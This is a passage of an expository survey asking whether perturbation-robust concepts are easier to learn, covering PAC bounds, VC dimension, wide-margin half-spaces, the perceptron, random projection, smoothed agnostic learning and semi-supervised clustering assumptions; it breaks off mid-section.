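# Perturbation Robustness and Sample Complexity: Are Insensitive Concepts Easier to Learn?

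## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The sample complexity of a machine learning problem is the number of examples an algorithm needs before its predictions become reliable. A rule is robust to perturbation if it keeps giving the same answers when someone alters its inputs slightly or replaces the rule itself with a cruder version. The two seem to be connected. *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (Arriaga and Vempala, 2006) puts the general claim as "more robust concepts are easier to learn" and gives the example of telling animals apart. Learning to tell an elephant from a dog seems to take a picture or two, while learning to tell an African elephant from an Indian one seems to take many more. A blurred elephant still looks nothing like a dog, but a small change to the ears may be enough to turn one kind of elephant into the other.

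People do behave somewhat like this. In *Visual Categorization with Random Projection*, Arriaga, Rutter and colleagues showed college students one artificial image from each of two unfamiliar categories, for up to ten seconds, and then asked them to sort sixteen more. The researchers scored each image by comparing its distance from the average of one category with its distance from the average of the other, so that an ambiguous image scored near zero. Students did worst on the low-scoring images, and so did a very simple neural network, which the researchers trained from scratch on each pair of images and tested on the rest. Because everyone got only one example per category, the experiment shows which images people get wrong but not how many examples they would need to learn a harder pair of categories. Answering that question requires a definition of learning.

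### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual definition goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984 and bears the name probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. An unknown distribution produces inputs x. A target concept c, the true rule, gives each input a label, here 0 or 1. The learner receives m labelled examples, each an independent draw, and returns a predictor h. The standard error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

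err(h) = P[h(x) ≠ c(x)]

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, the set of rules it considers. In the simplest setting, called realisable, the target belongs to H. The learner succeeds if its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of examples. The labelled sample complexity is the smallest number of labelled examples, m, with which some learner succeeds for every target in H and every distribution of inputs. This is a demanding requirement, whereas insensitivity is a property of only some targets, and often only relative to particular inputs.

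As Skalse (2023) notes in *VC Theory Overview*, the learner can succeed without ever proposing c itself, as long as its mistakes fall on inputs that rarely occur.

For a finite class, a short calculation gives a number of examples that is enough. Suppose the learner returns any rule in H that fits all its examples. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| rules are that bad, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

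m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

which is the finite-class bound in MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a course page. Take 1,000 rules and set ε = δ = 0.05. The logarithms are 6.91 and 3.00, their sum divided by 0.05 is about 198.1, and so 199 examples are enough.

The bound on the number of examples depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so modest pruning lowers it very little. Ruling out half the class before seeing any labels would reduce the bound from 199 to 185. To reduce it to 106, the learner would have to rule out all but ten rules.

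### Measuring the richness of a class

Most interesting classes are infinite, and for them the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) replaces ln|H| in bounds on sample size. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, threshold rules on a line label x as 1 when x ≥ a and as 0 otherwise. They can give a single point either label, but no threshold rule labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. Linear classifiers in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, and a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|.

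Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how the VC dimension d fixes the number of labels in the realisable setting. Up to constant factors it is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and no learner can do better across the whole class. The older guarantee, for a learner that returns any rule in H fitting its data, multiplied d by an extra ln(1/ε). Hanneke got rid of that factor by taking a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The vote need not itself be a rule in H. A learner that may step outside the class in this way is improper; a proper learner always returns a member of it.

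If no rule in H is perfect, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best one. In this agnostic setting, the number of examples needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², roughly twenty times as many at ε = 0.05 as when H contains a perfect rule. A stronger assumption about the labels can reduce this number without changing H. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, assumed that the labels follow a fixed rule outside H and that any two rules in H disagree on at most K inputs. They proved that the number then returns to order 1/ε, with a multiplier that grows as the cube root of K when d and δ stay fixed, up to logarithmic factors.

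The VC dimension takes no account of where the inputs fall. Rademacher complexity does. Take m inputs, toss a fair coin for each to get a random sign σₖ of +1 or −1, and see how closely the best rule in the class can match the coins:

R(H) = average over coin tosses of [ max over f in H of (1/m) Σ σₖ f(xₖ) ]

When rules answer +1 or −1, a class that shatters the sample has complexity 1, because some rule matches all the coins however they land, and a class with a single rule has complexity 0. With high probability, and for all rules in H at once, the gap between training error and true error is at most a constant times this complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√m. The formula for the complexity uses no labels, so unlabelled inputs are in principle enough to compute it, though the maximisation is very hard for many classes.

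### Insensitive to what?

Defining "insensitive" also requires four choices. One is whether to perturb the input or the predictor. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a predictor labels them by whether they exceed a threshold of 0.52. Shifting each input by up to 0.05 can change the label of one input in ten. Rounding the threshold to 0.5, with the inputs unchanged, changes the label of one input in fifty. Rounding is an example of an approximation operator A, a fixed procedure that turns each predictor f into a simpler one, Af. The approximation sensitivity of f is the average of |f(x) − Af(x)| over the inputs. In *PAC-learning with approximate predictors*, Turner and Kabán (2023) hypothesise that a target with low sensitivity is a "benign trait" of a learning problem. A predictor can be insensitive to both kinds of perturbation. If no inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, neither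 the shifts nor the rounding would change any label.

Requiring the target to be insensitive is also different from requiring the learner to return an insensitive predictor. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner whose predictor repeats the memorised label on every training input and follows the best-fitting rule everywhere else. Where the memorised label and the rule disagree, the prediction flips as soon as the input moves off the training point. This does not increase the standard error, so a learner can do well on an insensitive target and still return a sensitive predictor. *Robust Learning of Halfspaces Under Log-Concave Marginals* concerns linear boundaries, which are insensitive targets under a broad family of bell-like distributions because the share of inputs within distance r of the boundary is proportional to r. The paper nevertheless addresses the separate task of finding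 a predictor that has few inputs near its own boundary.

Requiring a predictor to be insensitive calls for a stricter measure of error. The perturbation set U(x) contains x and the altered versions of x that the predictor should withstand. The robust error of h is the probability that h gives the wrong label to some z in U(x). Because U(x) includes x, robust error is never smaller than standard error. Usually, h(z) counts as wrong if it differs from c(x), the label of the original input. Under this definition, even the true rule c can have nonzero robust error. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the target is a threshold at 0.5, and shifts can be as large as 0.05, the target's robust error is 10%, because inputs close to the threshold can cross it. If no inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the target's robust error would be zero. A distribution is robustly realisable when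 some rule in the class has zero robust error.

The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks (2023)* adopts the other reading, "exact-in-the-ball", which compares h(z) with c(z), the true label of the altered input. The target therefore has no robust error by definition. A learned threshold at 0.52 has a standard error of 2%, because it mislabels inputs in the strip between 0.50 and 0.52, but a robust error of 12%, because an adversary can push any input within 0.05 of the strip into it. The thesis proves that, on this reading, no non-trivial class is robustly learnable against an adversary if the learner must cope with every distribution of inputs. The threshold example hints at why, since PAC learning tolerates errors in regions where inputs rarely fall, and an adversary can move inputs there.

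Perturbations can be random or chosen by an adversary, and the two can have very different effects in high dimensions. For a flat boundary in a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random perturbation of length r typically moves the input toward or away from the boundary by about r/100, whereas an adversary who knows where the boundary lies can move the input the full distance r toward it. An input's label may therefore stay the same under nearly all random perturbations of a given size and still change under an adversarial one of the same size.

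Finally, "easier to learn" can mean needing fewer labelled examples, fewer unlabelled examples or less computation. A hospital, for instance, may have many scans but few diagnoses to go with them. Skalse notes that, under widely held assumptions, there are classes for which a polynomial amount of data is enough, but fitting a rule to that data takes exponential time. Robustness may therefore reduce the need for one of these resources without reducing the need for another.

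### Fewer candidates

Let Hₜ be the set of rules in H whose sensitivity, under whichever measure is chosen, is at most t. Every rule in Hₜ is also in H, so a learner that succeeds for every target in H also succeeds for every target in Hₜ with the same number of examples. A better learner may exist for the smaller set. Knowing that the target is insensitive therefore never raises the number of labels needed for a given standard error. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of Hₜ are also no larger than those of H.

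This argument does not cover robust error, which is a harder goal. It also depends on the learner's information being correct. If the best rule in H is sensitive, a learner confined to Hₜ can only choose a worse one, however many labels it gets.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that insensitive concepts need fewer labels. Suppose the data fall into ten separate clusters, and the class contains every rule that gives each cluster a single label. If perturbations are too small to move an input from one cluster to another, all 1,024 rules are insensitive. Knowing that the target is insensitive then rules none of them out, and the finite-class bound stays at 199. Fewer labels are needed only when Hₜ is much less rich than H. Skalse suggests that something similar could explain why neural networks learn from far less data than their VC dimension would require, since the targets that come up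 in practice may lie in a subset of much lower VC dimension.

The size of Hₜ often depends on where the inputs fall, so unlabelled data can help. For thresholds on a line, one simple learner puts its threshold at the smallest example labelled 1. Its error exceeds ε only if no example lands in a strip of probability ε just above the true threshold. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so 59 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. Now suppose that half the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the other half between 0.6 and 1, and that no shift of up to 0.05 changes any label. The true threshold must then lie in the gap or outside the range of the inputs. One labelled example from each side of the gap therefore determines the label of every input, and six random examples include both sides with probability about 97%.

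To do this, the learner needs to know about the gap, which a large enough collection of unlabelled inputs will reveal. Approximation sensitivity can also be estimated from unlabelled data, as Turner and Kabán do, because it averages over inputs and does not use their labels. A learner that already knows the input distribution can determine Hₜ without collecting any unlabelled inputs.

Sensitivity alone does not make a concept hard to learn, though. The parity rule labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the label, so no rule is more sensitive to bit flips. If H contains only parity, the learner can return it without looking at any data, and Hanneke gives the sample complexity of a one-rule class as zero. If H contains only parity and its exact opposite, which is just as sensitive, one labelled example is enough to decide between them.

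At ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound is still 60 examples for the one-rule class and 74 for the pair. These are upper bounds, so that many examples suffice, but far fewer may be enough. A smaller upper bound for insensitive targets therefore doesn't prove that they need fewer labels than the class as a whole. Proving this also requires a lower bound showing that no learner can learn every target in the full class with so few labels.

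## Linear classifiers with a wide margin

For linear classifiers, mathematicians have proved bounds in both directions, and together they establish a large saving. A linear classifier, also called a half-space, multiplies each attribute of an input by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input by the sign of the total, here +1 or −1. In a photograph, the attributes might be the brightness of each pixel. Let w be the vector of weights, scaled to length one, and suppose that no input is longer than one. The data have margin γ if some w satisfies

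y(w · x) ≥ γ

for every input x and its label y. The size of w · x is the distance from x to the boundary, which in this simple version passes through the origin. Moving an input by less than γ therefore cannot change its label, even if an adversary picks the direction.

Arriaga and Vempala introduced robust concepts in 1999. In Arriaga and colleagues' restatement of the definition, a concept's robustness is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, which for a half-space is the margin. Arriaga and Vempala's main result for half-spaces is that a learner can find a robust one in linear time, from a number of examples that depends on the margin and the acceptable error but not on the number of attributes.

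They also write that "a multitude of psychological studies" support the claim that more robust concepts are easier to learn. Psychologists have found that people favour well-separated categories. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that the basic categories in everyday taxonomies are the ones most differentiated from one another. That fits the claim, but it concerns which categories people use, not how many examples they needed to learn them, so the case for fewer labels rests on the mathematics.

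### Counting the perceptron's mistakes

The perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, shows why the bound does not depend on the number of attributes. It starts with all its weights at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. When it mislabels an input x whose label is y, it adds yx to its weights. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

Moran, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *On the Perceptron's Compression*, set out the classic proof that this algorithm makes few mistakes. Let w separate the data with margin γ, and let v be the perceptron's weights after t mistakes. Each mistake adds at least γ to v · w, because y(w · x) is at least γ. Each mistake also adds at most 1 to the squared length of v. The new squared length is |v|² + 2y(v · x) + |x|², and the middle term cannot be positive when the perceptron has just got x wrong. Therefore

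γt ≤ v · w ≤ |v| ≤ √t

and t is at most 1/γ². With γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees and however many attributes they have.

A limit on the perceptron's mistakes also limits the number of examples it needs. Blum (2006), in *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection*, notes that if the perceptron runs through 1/(εγ²) random examples and stops at a random point, its expected error is at most ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 2,000 examples, on which the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, a rate of 5%. This rate bounds the expected error because each example is labeled before it is used to update the weights.

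Without a margin requirement, a learner can need many more examples. Suppose there are 10,000 attributes and 10,000 equally common inputs, each with a single attribute equal to one and the rest equal to zero. A linear classifier can give these inputs any labels, by choosing the sign of each weight, so knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict the others. If the labels were chosen by fair coin tosses, a learner with m examples would on average mislabel half of the inputs it had not seen, and its expected error would be ½(1 − 1/10,000)^m. This falls to 5% only after about 23,000 examples. So for any given learner, some target needs at least about that many examples, whereas 2,000 are enough for every target with a margin of 0.1.

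### One hundred in place of 10,001

In the hard case above, weights of ±0.01 separate any labelling of the 10,000 inputs, but with a narrow margin of 0.01. The number of inputs equals 1/0.01². If only 100 of the inputs occur, weights of ±0.1 on their attributes give every labelling a margin of 0.1. So rules with this wider margin can label those 100 points in every possible way.

No larger set has this property. Take any m inputs of length at most one and give each a random sign. The squared length of the signed sum is at most m on average, so some choice of signs produces a sum no longer than √m. If a rule separated that labelling with margin γ, then w · (signed sum) would be at least γm. So γm is at most √m, which again means m is at most 1/γ². For 10,000 attributes and γ = 0.1, the relevant complexity is 100, compared with a VC dimension of 10,001 for linear classifiers in general. This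 count is an instance of the VC_U dimension, with balls of radius γ as the perturbation sets. The VC_U dimension is the largest number of points whose whole perturbation sets a class can label in every way.

The same 100 points give the matching lower bound. If they are equally common, any learner needs about 230 examples to bring its expected error down to 5% on the hardest labelling. Making most of them rare increases this number, which is in general of order 1/(γ²ε), like the perceptron's upper bound. The limit on mistakes is exact, because an opponent who always reveals the label that a deterministic learner did not predict can force 100 mistakes and still leave data with a margin of 0.1.

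A wide margin also rules out most labellings of a fixed set of inputs. The perceptron's final weights are a sum of at most 1/γ² signed examples, so those examples and their labels are enough to reconstruct its answer. Moran and colleagues recount a proof, based on this fact, that n points have at most (2(n + 1))^(1/γ²) labellings with margin γ. For 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, this is about 2^1,429, compared with 2^10,000 without the margin if the points are linearly independent. With ε = δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound then gives 19,867 examples with the margin and 138,689 without it. Both figures are much higher than the perceptron's 2,000, partly because the bound covers every learner that picks a labelling from the list and fits its data, and partly because it guarantees low error with high probability instead of on average.

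A learner does have to use the margin, however. Suppose every positive input has its first attribute and one of 9,999 others equal to one, before scaling, and the negative inputs are the same with the signs reversed. The sign of the first attribute gives the label, with a margin of 0.71. A learner that has seen 100 examples could put a weight of −1 on the first attribute, +2 on every other attribute in its sample and zero elsewhere. This rule fits all 100 examples but mislabels about 99% of all inputs. Its margin on the sample is only about 0.035, so a support vector machine, which returns the separator with the widest margin, would not choose it.

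### Random projection

The saving also has a geometric explanation, which is the one that Arriaga and Vempala gave. Random projection replaces the attributes of each input with k new ones, each a random weighted sum of the old ones. The weights can be as simple as +1 and −1, chosen by tossing a coin, and the learner can fix them before it sees any data. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says that this hardly changes the geometry. In the version that Blum takes from Arriaga and Vempala, the squared distance between two given points changes by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, after rescaling, with probability at least

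1 − 2e^(−(γ² − γ³)k/4)

To preserve all the distances among m points, it is enough for k to be of order ln(m)/γ².

The projection preserves a margin because the lemma applies to w as well as to the inputs. If the angles between w and the inputs change by no more than γ/2, the projected w still separates the projected inputs with a margin of about γ/2. For m = 1,000 inputs and γ = 0.1, ln(m)/γ² is about 690, so up to a constant factor, the projection reduces a problem with 10,000 attributes to one with several hundred. The learner needs only as many labels as the smaller problem requires.

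The constant factor matters at this scale. In *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012) proved a version with explicit constants. To keep half of a 0.1 margin for 1,000 inputs with 95% probability, their theorem requires about 80,000 new attributes, eight times the original 10,000. The true requirement is lower. Projection changes the cosine of the angle between w and an input by about 1/√k, and a normal approximation suggests that roughly 6,000 attributes would be enough. That is still only a modest reduction from 10,000, so for these numbers the perceptron argument is a much better guide to how many labels are needed. Projection is more useful when the original dimension is far larger.

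In the extreme case, where k is one, Blum shows that a randomly chosen linear separator has error of at most ½ − γ/4 with probability at least of order γ. With a margin of γ = 0.1, a learner that keeps trying random separators can therefore expect to find one with error of at most 47.5% after on the order of ten tries. Boosting can then combine many such separators, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate classifier.

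Arriaga and Vempala also proposed random projection as a way for the brain to reduce what it has to process, since a layer of neurons with fixed random connections could perform it. Arriaga and colleagues tested whether 48 college students could still categorise images after such a reduction. Some of the images were random summaries of larger ones, reduced in one version from as many as 500 × 500 pixels to 6 × 6. The students sorted the summaries with no statistically significant loss of accuracy, which shows that the summaries kept enough information for the task. The experiment does not show that brains make such summaries, and the particular projections it used are not guaranteed to preserve margins.

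### When projection loses the margin

Whether a random projection preserves the margin depends on how the margin is measured. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample for inputs of unlimited length, with two positive points at (−a, 1) and (a, 1) and two negative points at (−a, −1) and (a, −1). Every point is at distance 1 from the horizontal boundary, whatever the value of a. When a = 1, projecting the points onto a random line keeps the classes apart half of the time. When a = 10, it does so only about 6% of the time, and the chance goes to zero as a grows. Scaling the inputs to length at most one removes the counterexample, because the margin at a = 10 is then about 0.1 instead of 1.

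Even with proper scaling, the guarantee covers only a finite set of points. Blum's version for a whole distribution uses on the order of ln(1/(εδ))/γ² new attributes, and the projected data are separable at margin γ/2 except for a share ε of the inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of attributes would be infinite if ε were zero. For one projection to work for every wide-margin labelling of n points at once, Moran and colleagues put the sufficient number of attributes at order ln(n/δ)/γ⁴, which is a hundred times more than for a single labelling when γ = 0.1.

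Later work replaced the worst-case margin with the angles between the classifier and all the inputs. In *Structure from Randomness*, Kabán and Durrant proved error bounds for half-spaces that depend on the cosines of these angles. The bounds apply when there are more attributes than examples, both for learning from projected data and for learning in the original space. If the data are projected to k = 400 dimensions, an input whose cosine is 0.1 has about a 2% chance of landing on the wrong side of the projected boundary, and one whose cosine is 0.01 has about a 42% chance. If inputs of the second kind are rare, they add little to the average error, although they would reduce the worst-case margin to 0.01.

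Random projection can also be used when the data have no explicit list of attributes but do have a kernel, a similarity score K(x, z) that equals the inner product of x and z in some other space, possibly one of infinite dimension. If the data have a wide margin in that space, a learner can draw unlabelled inputs as reference points and describe every input by its similarity to each of them. Blum shows that (8/ε)(1/γ² + ln(1/δ)) reference points are enough for some linear rule on these similarities to have error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. At γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 16,500 unlabelled inputs. The learner builds this representation without labels and needs them only to find the rule. Blum also reports that, for an arbitrary kernel, no efficient method can build such a representation without access to the input distribution.

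### When only most inputs respect the margin

Real data usually include some inputs that are too close to the boundary. If these violations are very rare, the earlier argument still works, because a sample will probably contain none. With one violation per 100,000 inputs, a sample of 2,000 has none 98% of the time. The perceptron theorem that Moran and colleagues prove requires only that the sample is likely to have a wide margin, so the target need not be linear.

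With more violations, no wide-margin rule fits the sample, and the number of labels can rise from order 1/(γ²ε) to order 1/(γ²ε²), or from 2,000 to 40,000 in the running example if one ignores constants. How far it rises depends on the share L of training examples that lie within γ of the learned boundary or on its wrong side. Leaving aside logarithmic factors and the failure probability, bounds of this type limit the true error to

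L + √(L/(γ²m)) + 1/(γ²m)

up to constants. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the last two terms add one percentage point when L is zero and three when L is 4%. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives the first bound that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, this share, the failure probability and the number of examples. A few inputs near the boundary therefore reduce the saving without destroying it.

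But they can make the computation much harder. Without restrictions on the inputs or the label noise, finding a half-space that does even slightly better than guessing is intractable under standard complexity assumptions. The perceptron is fast because its data are cleanly separable.

### Intersections of half-spaces

An intersection of k half-spaces labels an input positive only if all k of them do. In two dimensions, for example, three half-spaces can enclose a triangle. If every input is at least γ from the boundary of the region, the saving in labels carries over. In n dimensions, these intersections have VC dimension of order at most nk log k, and a random projection can preserve all k boundaries at once, since each just adds one more vector to the list. In effect, 1/γ² takes the place of n, up to logarithmic factors. (Data can also fall into well-separated groups that no small set of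 flat boundaries divides, and this argument does not cover them.)

Running time behaves differently. For one half-space with a margin, the perceptron's time is nearly proportional to n/(γ²ε). According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025), it is not known whether any algorithm can learn the intersection of two such half-spaces in time polynomial in n, 1/γ and 1/ε when the margin is the only assumption. Algorithms that use the labels only by measuring their correlation with chosen functions of the input cannot, because even to beat guessing, their running time must be n raised to a power of order log(1/γ).

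A margin still helps to some extent. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm that learns an intersection of two arbitrary half-spaces, with no margin, in time less than exponential in n. For any function of k half-spaces, the exponent of its running time is √n · (log n)^O(k). For intersections of k half-spaces with margin γ, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel, 2026) reduces the exponent to order √(n log(1/γ) log k), where k appears only as √(log k) instead of in the power of log n. Both algorithms assume that some rule in the class labels every example correctly.

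### Competing with a rule that withstands noise

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, dealt with noisy labels by relaxing the learner's goal. An agnostic learner must come within ε of the best rule in the class. Their smoothed learner must come within ε of

opt(σ) = min over f in H of P[f(x + σz) ≠ y]

where z is random Gaussian noise. The learner trains on unperturbed inputs and its own error is measured on unperturbed inputs. The noise affects only the rule it competes with. At σ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning, and as σ grows the benchmark becomes easier to match.

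The change makes little difference if the boundary of a good rule is far from the data. Suppose a half-space classifies every input correctly and σ = 0.04. If every input is 0.1 from the boundary, the noise flips 0.6% of the labels, so the benchmark is close to zero. If every input is 0.01 away, the noise flips 40% of them, and the learner's guarantee is very weak. The number of attributes doesn't affect these figures, because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its typical size is σ in any dimension.

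The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, then turns the polynomial into a classifier. A sharp boundary is hard for a polynomial to approximate, but averaging over the noise blurs it into a gradual slope, which a polynomial of much lower degree can approximate. Since a polynomial of degree D in n attributes has roughly n^D terms, a lower degree means less computation. The degree needed depends on σ and on the rule's Gaussian surface area, which is the area of its boundary weighted by the Gaussian density. This surface area is bounded by a constant for a half-space and is of order √(log k) for an intersection of k half-spaces.

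When inputs lie within distance one of the origin, the learner first applies a random projection. Learning intersections of k half-spaces then takes a number of examples equal to k raised to a polynomial in log k, 1/σ and 1/ε, regardless of the number of attributes. Choosing a small enough σ gives a result about margins, in which the learner competes with the rule that makes the fewest errors when an adversary can move each input by γ. With this result, Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved the best running time for the margin problem from k^poly(k/(γε)) to k^poly(log k/(γε)).

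This method mainly saves computation time. Consider a single half-space with 100 attributes, inputs of unlimited length but with Gaussian-like tails, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. Ignoring constants, the ordinary agnostic bound guarantees success with about 42,000 labeled examples, but a learner that checked every way a half-space could label them would have to consider about 10^300 possibilities. According to Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, the best known smoothed algorithm has complexity n raised to a power of order log(1/ε)/σ², up to logarithmic factors in 1/σ. Here that power is about 12, which gives a complexity of about 10^24. This is far less computation than checking 10^300 possibilities, but the algorithm's guarantee requires far more examples than the 42,000 that suffice when computation is unlimited.

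Diakonikolas and Kane also proved that this is close to the best that statistical query algorithms can do. These algorithms request averages over the distribution, which they receive with limited precision, instead of looking at individual examples. Many standard learning methods fit this description. For half-spaces with Gaussian inputs, any such algorithm needs complexity of n to a power of order 1/σ² + log(1/ε), provided that σ is at least ε. Without smoothing, the power is of order 1/ε², or 400 at ε = 0.05. These results limit computation by this kind of algorithm and don't change the number of labels that a learner needs in principle.

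Others have since extended the smoothed approach to new kinds of input. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) covers a wider range of distributions and reduces the number of examples needed. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) adapts the definition to strings of bits by replacing Gaussian noise with random bit flips.

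## Classes separated by gaps in the data

For half-spaces with a margin, the boundary is flat and no data lie near it. If the boundary is not assumed to be flat, the gap in the data may barely reduce the number of examples needed for learning.

In the ten-dimensional unit cube, each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1. If each number can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 inputs, and any two are at least 0.25 apart. We can label each input by a coin toss and give the same label to everything within distance 0.1 of it. These neighbourhoods don't overlap, so every possible labelling of the inputs is an insensitive target, meaning that no shift of up to 0.1 changes an input's label.

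As with the 10,000 single-attribute inputs in the previous section, knowing some of the labels doesn't help a learner predict the others. If the inputs are equally common, then by the same calculation, some labelling requires about 22 million examples for an expected error of 5%. The grid has only 25 points in two dimensions, where the calculation gives 57 examples, but about 95 trillion points in twenty dimensions. By contrast, linear classifiers on the ten-dimensional cube have VC dimension 11 even with no margin.

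### Lipschitz and nearest-neighbour classifiers

The grid illustrates a general bound. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ρ(x, z)

for all inputs x and z, where ρ is the distance between them. To use f as a classifier, take its sign. If f is at least 1 or at most −1 at every input that occurs, then a shift of less than 1/L cannot change the prediction, so L = 10 corresponds to the 0.1 of the grid example. The distance need not be the ordinary one. For strings of text it could be the number of edits that turn one into the other.

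Two inputs with opposite labels must then be at least 2/L apart, because f has to climb from −1 to 1 between them. From this, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, derived a limit on the richness of the class. The largest set that these functions can label in every possible way is no larger than the largest set of inputs with all distances at least 2/L. How large such a set can be depends on the doubling dimension of the data, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius that it takes to cover any ball. If a Lipschitz classifier fits all n of its examples, then with high probability its error is at most of order D/n, up to logarithmic factors, where

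D ≤ (16 · L · diameter)^(doubling dimension)

The constant in the bound is loose. If distance in the cube is the largest difference in any coordinate, the diameter is 1 and the doubling dimension is 10, so for L = 10 the bound on D is about 10^22. But the grid shows that D does grow exponentially with dimension.

The exponent depends on the dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of attributes. If all the inputs lay on one two-dimensional face of the cube, only 25 grid points would remain, and a learner that works from distances wouldn't need to know which face. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) gives bounds for data that lie near, but not necessarily on, a set of low doubling dimension. The bounds trade off that dimension against the average distance from the set.

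The simplest classifier of this kind copies the label of the nearest training example. Cover and Hart's classic 1967 analysis of this nearest-neighbour rule implies that its excess error shrinks like n^(−1/(dimension + 1)), so halving it in ten dimensions would take 2,048 times as many examples. Gottlieb and colleagues showed that this rate is too pessimistic when a perfect classifier exists. For some distributions, the error can still stay high until the number of examples approaches (L + 1)^(dimension), where L now measures how fast the probability of label 1 changes with distance. If that probability can go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.25, then L = 4, and in ten dimensions the threshold is 5^10, again about 9.8 million examples. But once the sample passes a size of order (L · diameter)^(dimension), the error falls roughly as 1/n, so doubling the data about halves it.

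### Letting unlabelled inputs reveal the clusters

The grid is hard because its inputs fall into 9.8 million separate groups. Real data may form far fewer. Suppose they form k clusters more than 0.1 apart, and any two inputs in the same cluster are connected by a chain of inputs that can occur, each less than 0.1 from the next. A target that is insensitive to shifts of 0.1 cannot change its label along such a chain, so it gives each cluster a single label. A learner with enough unlabelled inputs can find the clusters by linking every pair less than 0.1 apart, and then needs only k labels, one per cluster.

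If the clusters are equally common and the learner labels inputs at random, the number of labels follows from the coupon collector's problem. When j clusters already have a label, the next example comes from a new one with probability (k − j)/k, so the wait is k/(k − j) examples on average. Adding up the waits gives

k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ≈ k(ln k + 0.58)

For 100 clusters, that is about 519 labels, and 760 are enough to keep the chance of missing one or more clusters to at most 5%. A learner that could choose which inputs to label would need only 100. Rare clusters may take much longer to turn up, but missing them adds little to the error.

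High-dimensional data still requires many examples, because the unlabelled inputs must be dense enough to link each cluster together. A cluster that fills a region of ten-dimensional space could require millions of them. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, analysed when unlabelled data can reduce the need for labelled data. According to Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, the 2008 results for predicting numerical values show faster learning when the gaps are wider than about u^(−1/d) and narrower than about ℓ^(−1/d), where u and ℓ are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples and d is the dimension. With a million unlabelled examples, a thousand labelled ones and ten dimensions, those limits are about 0.25 and 0.5, ignoring constants. Narrower gaps are too small to detect even with the unlabelled data, and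 wider ones can be detected with the labelled examples alone.

Unlabelled inputs are unnecessary if every cluster is smaller, measured across its widest point, than the gaps around it. The nearest-neighbour rule is then always right once it has one label from each cluster, because the closest labelled example is always in the same cluster as the input. Unlabelled inputs matter more for long or winding clusters, such as two interlocking crescents, where the closest labelled example may well be in a different cluster.

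### Balcan and Blum's compatibility framework

In the usual PAC model, a learner can assume that the target belongs to H but cannot express the belief that the target avoids cutting through clusters. *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) extends the model to include such beliefs.

The learner chooses a compatibility notion χ(f, x), a score between 0 and 1 for how well a rule f suits an input x. For linear classifiers, the score could be 1 if x is farther than γ from the boundary of f and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average score from 1 gives the rule's unlabelled error rate, which here is the share of inputs within γ of its boundary. A rule's overall compatibility has to be an average over inputs so that the learner can estimate it from a sample. Balcan (2008) points out in *New Theoretical Frameworks for Machine Learning* that the width of the empty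 strip around a boundary would not qualify, because the learner cannot tell from a small sample whether a strip is empty or very rarely contains an input.

Next, the learner estimates the unlabelled error rate of every rule in H from unlabelled examples and discards the rules that score badly. It then uses labelled examples to choose among the rest. If H is finite and the target is perfectly compatible, it is enough to have

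(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε unlabelled examples

(ln|H_χ(ε)| + ln(2/δ)) / ε labelled examples

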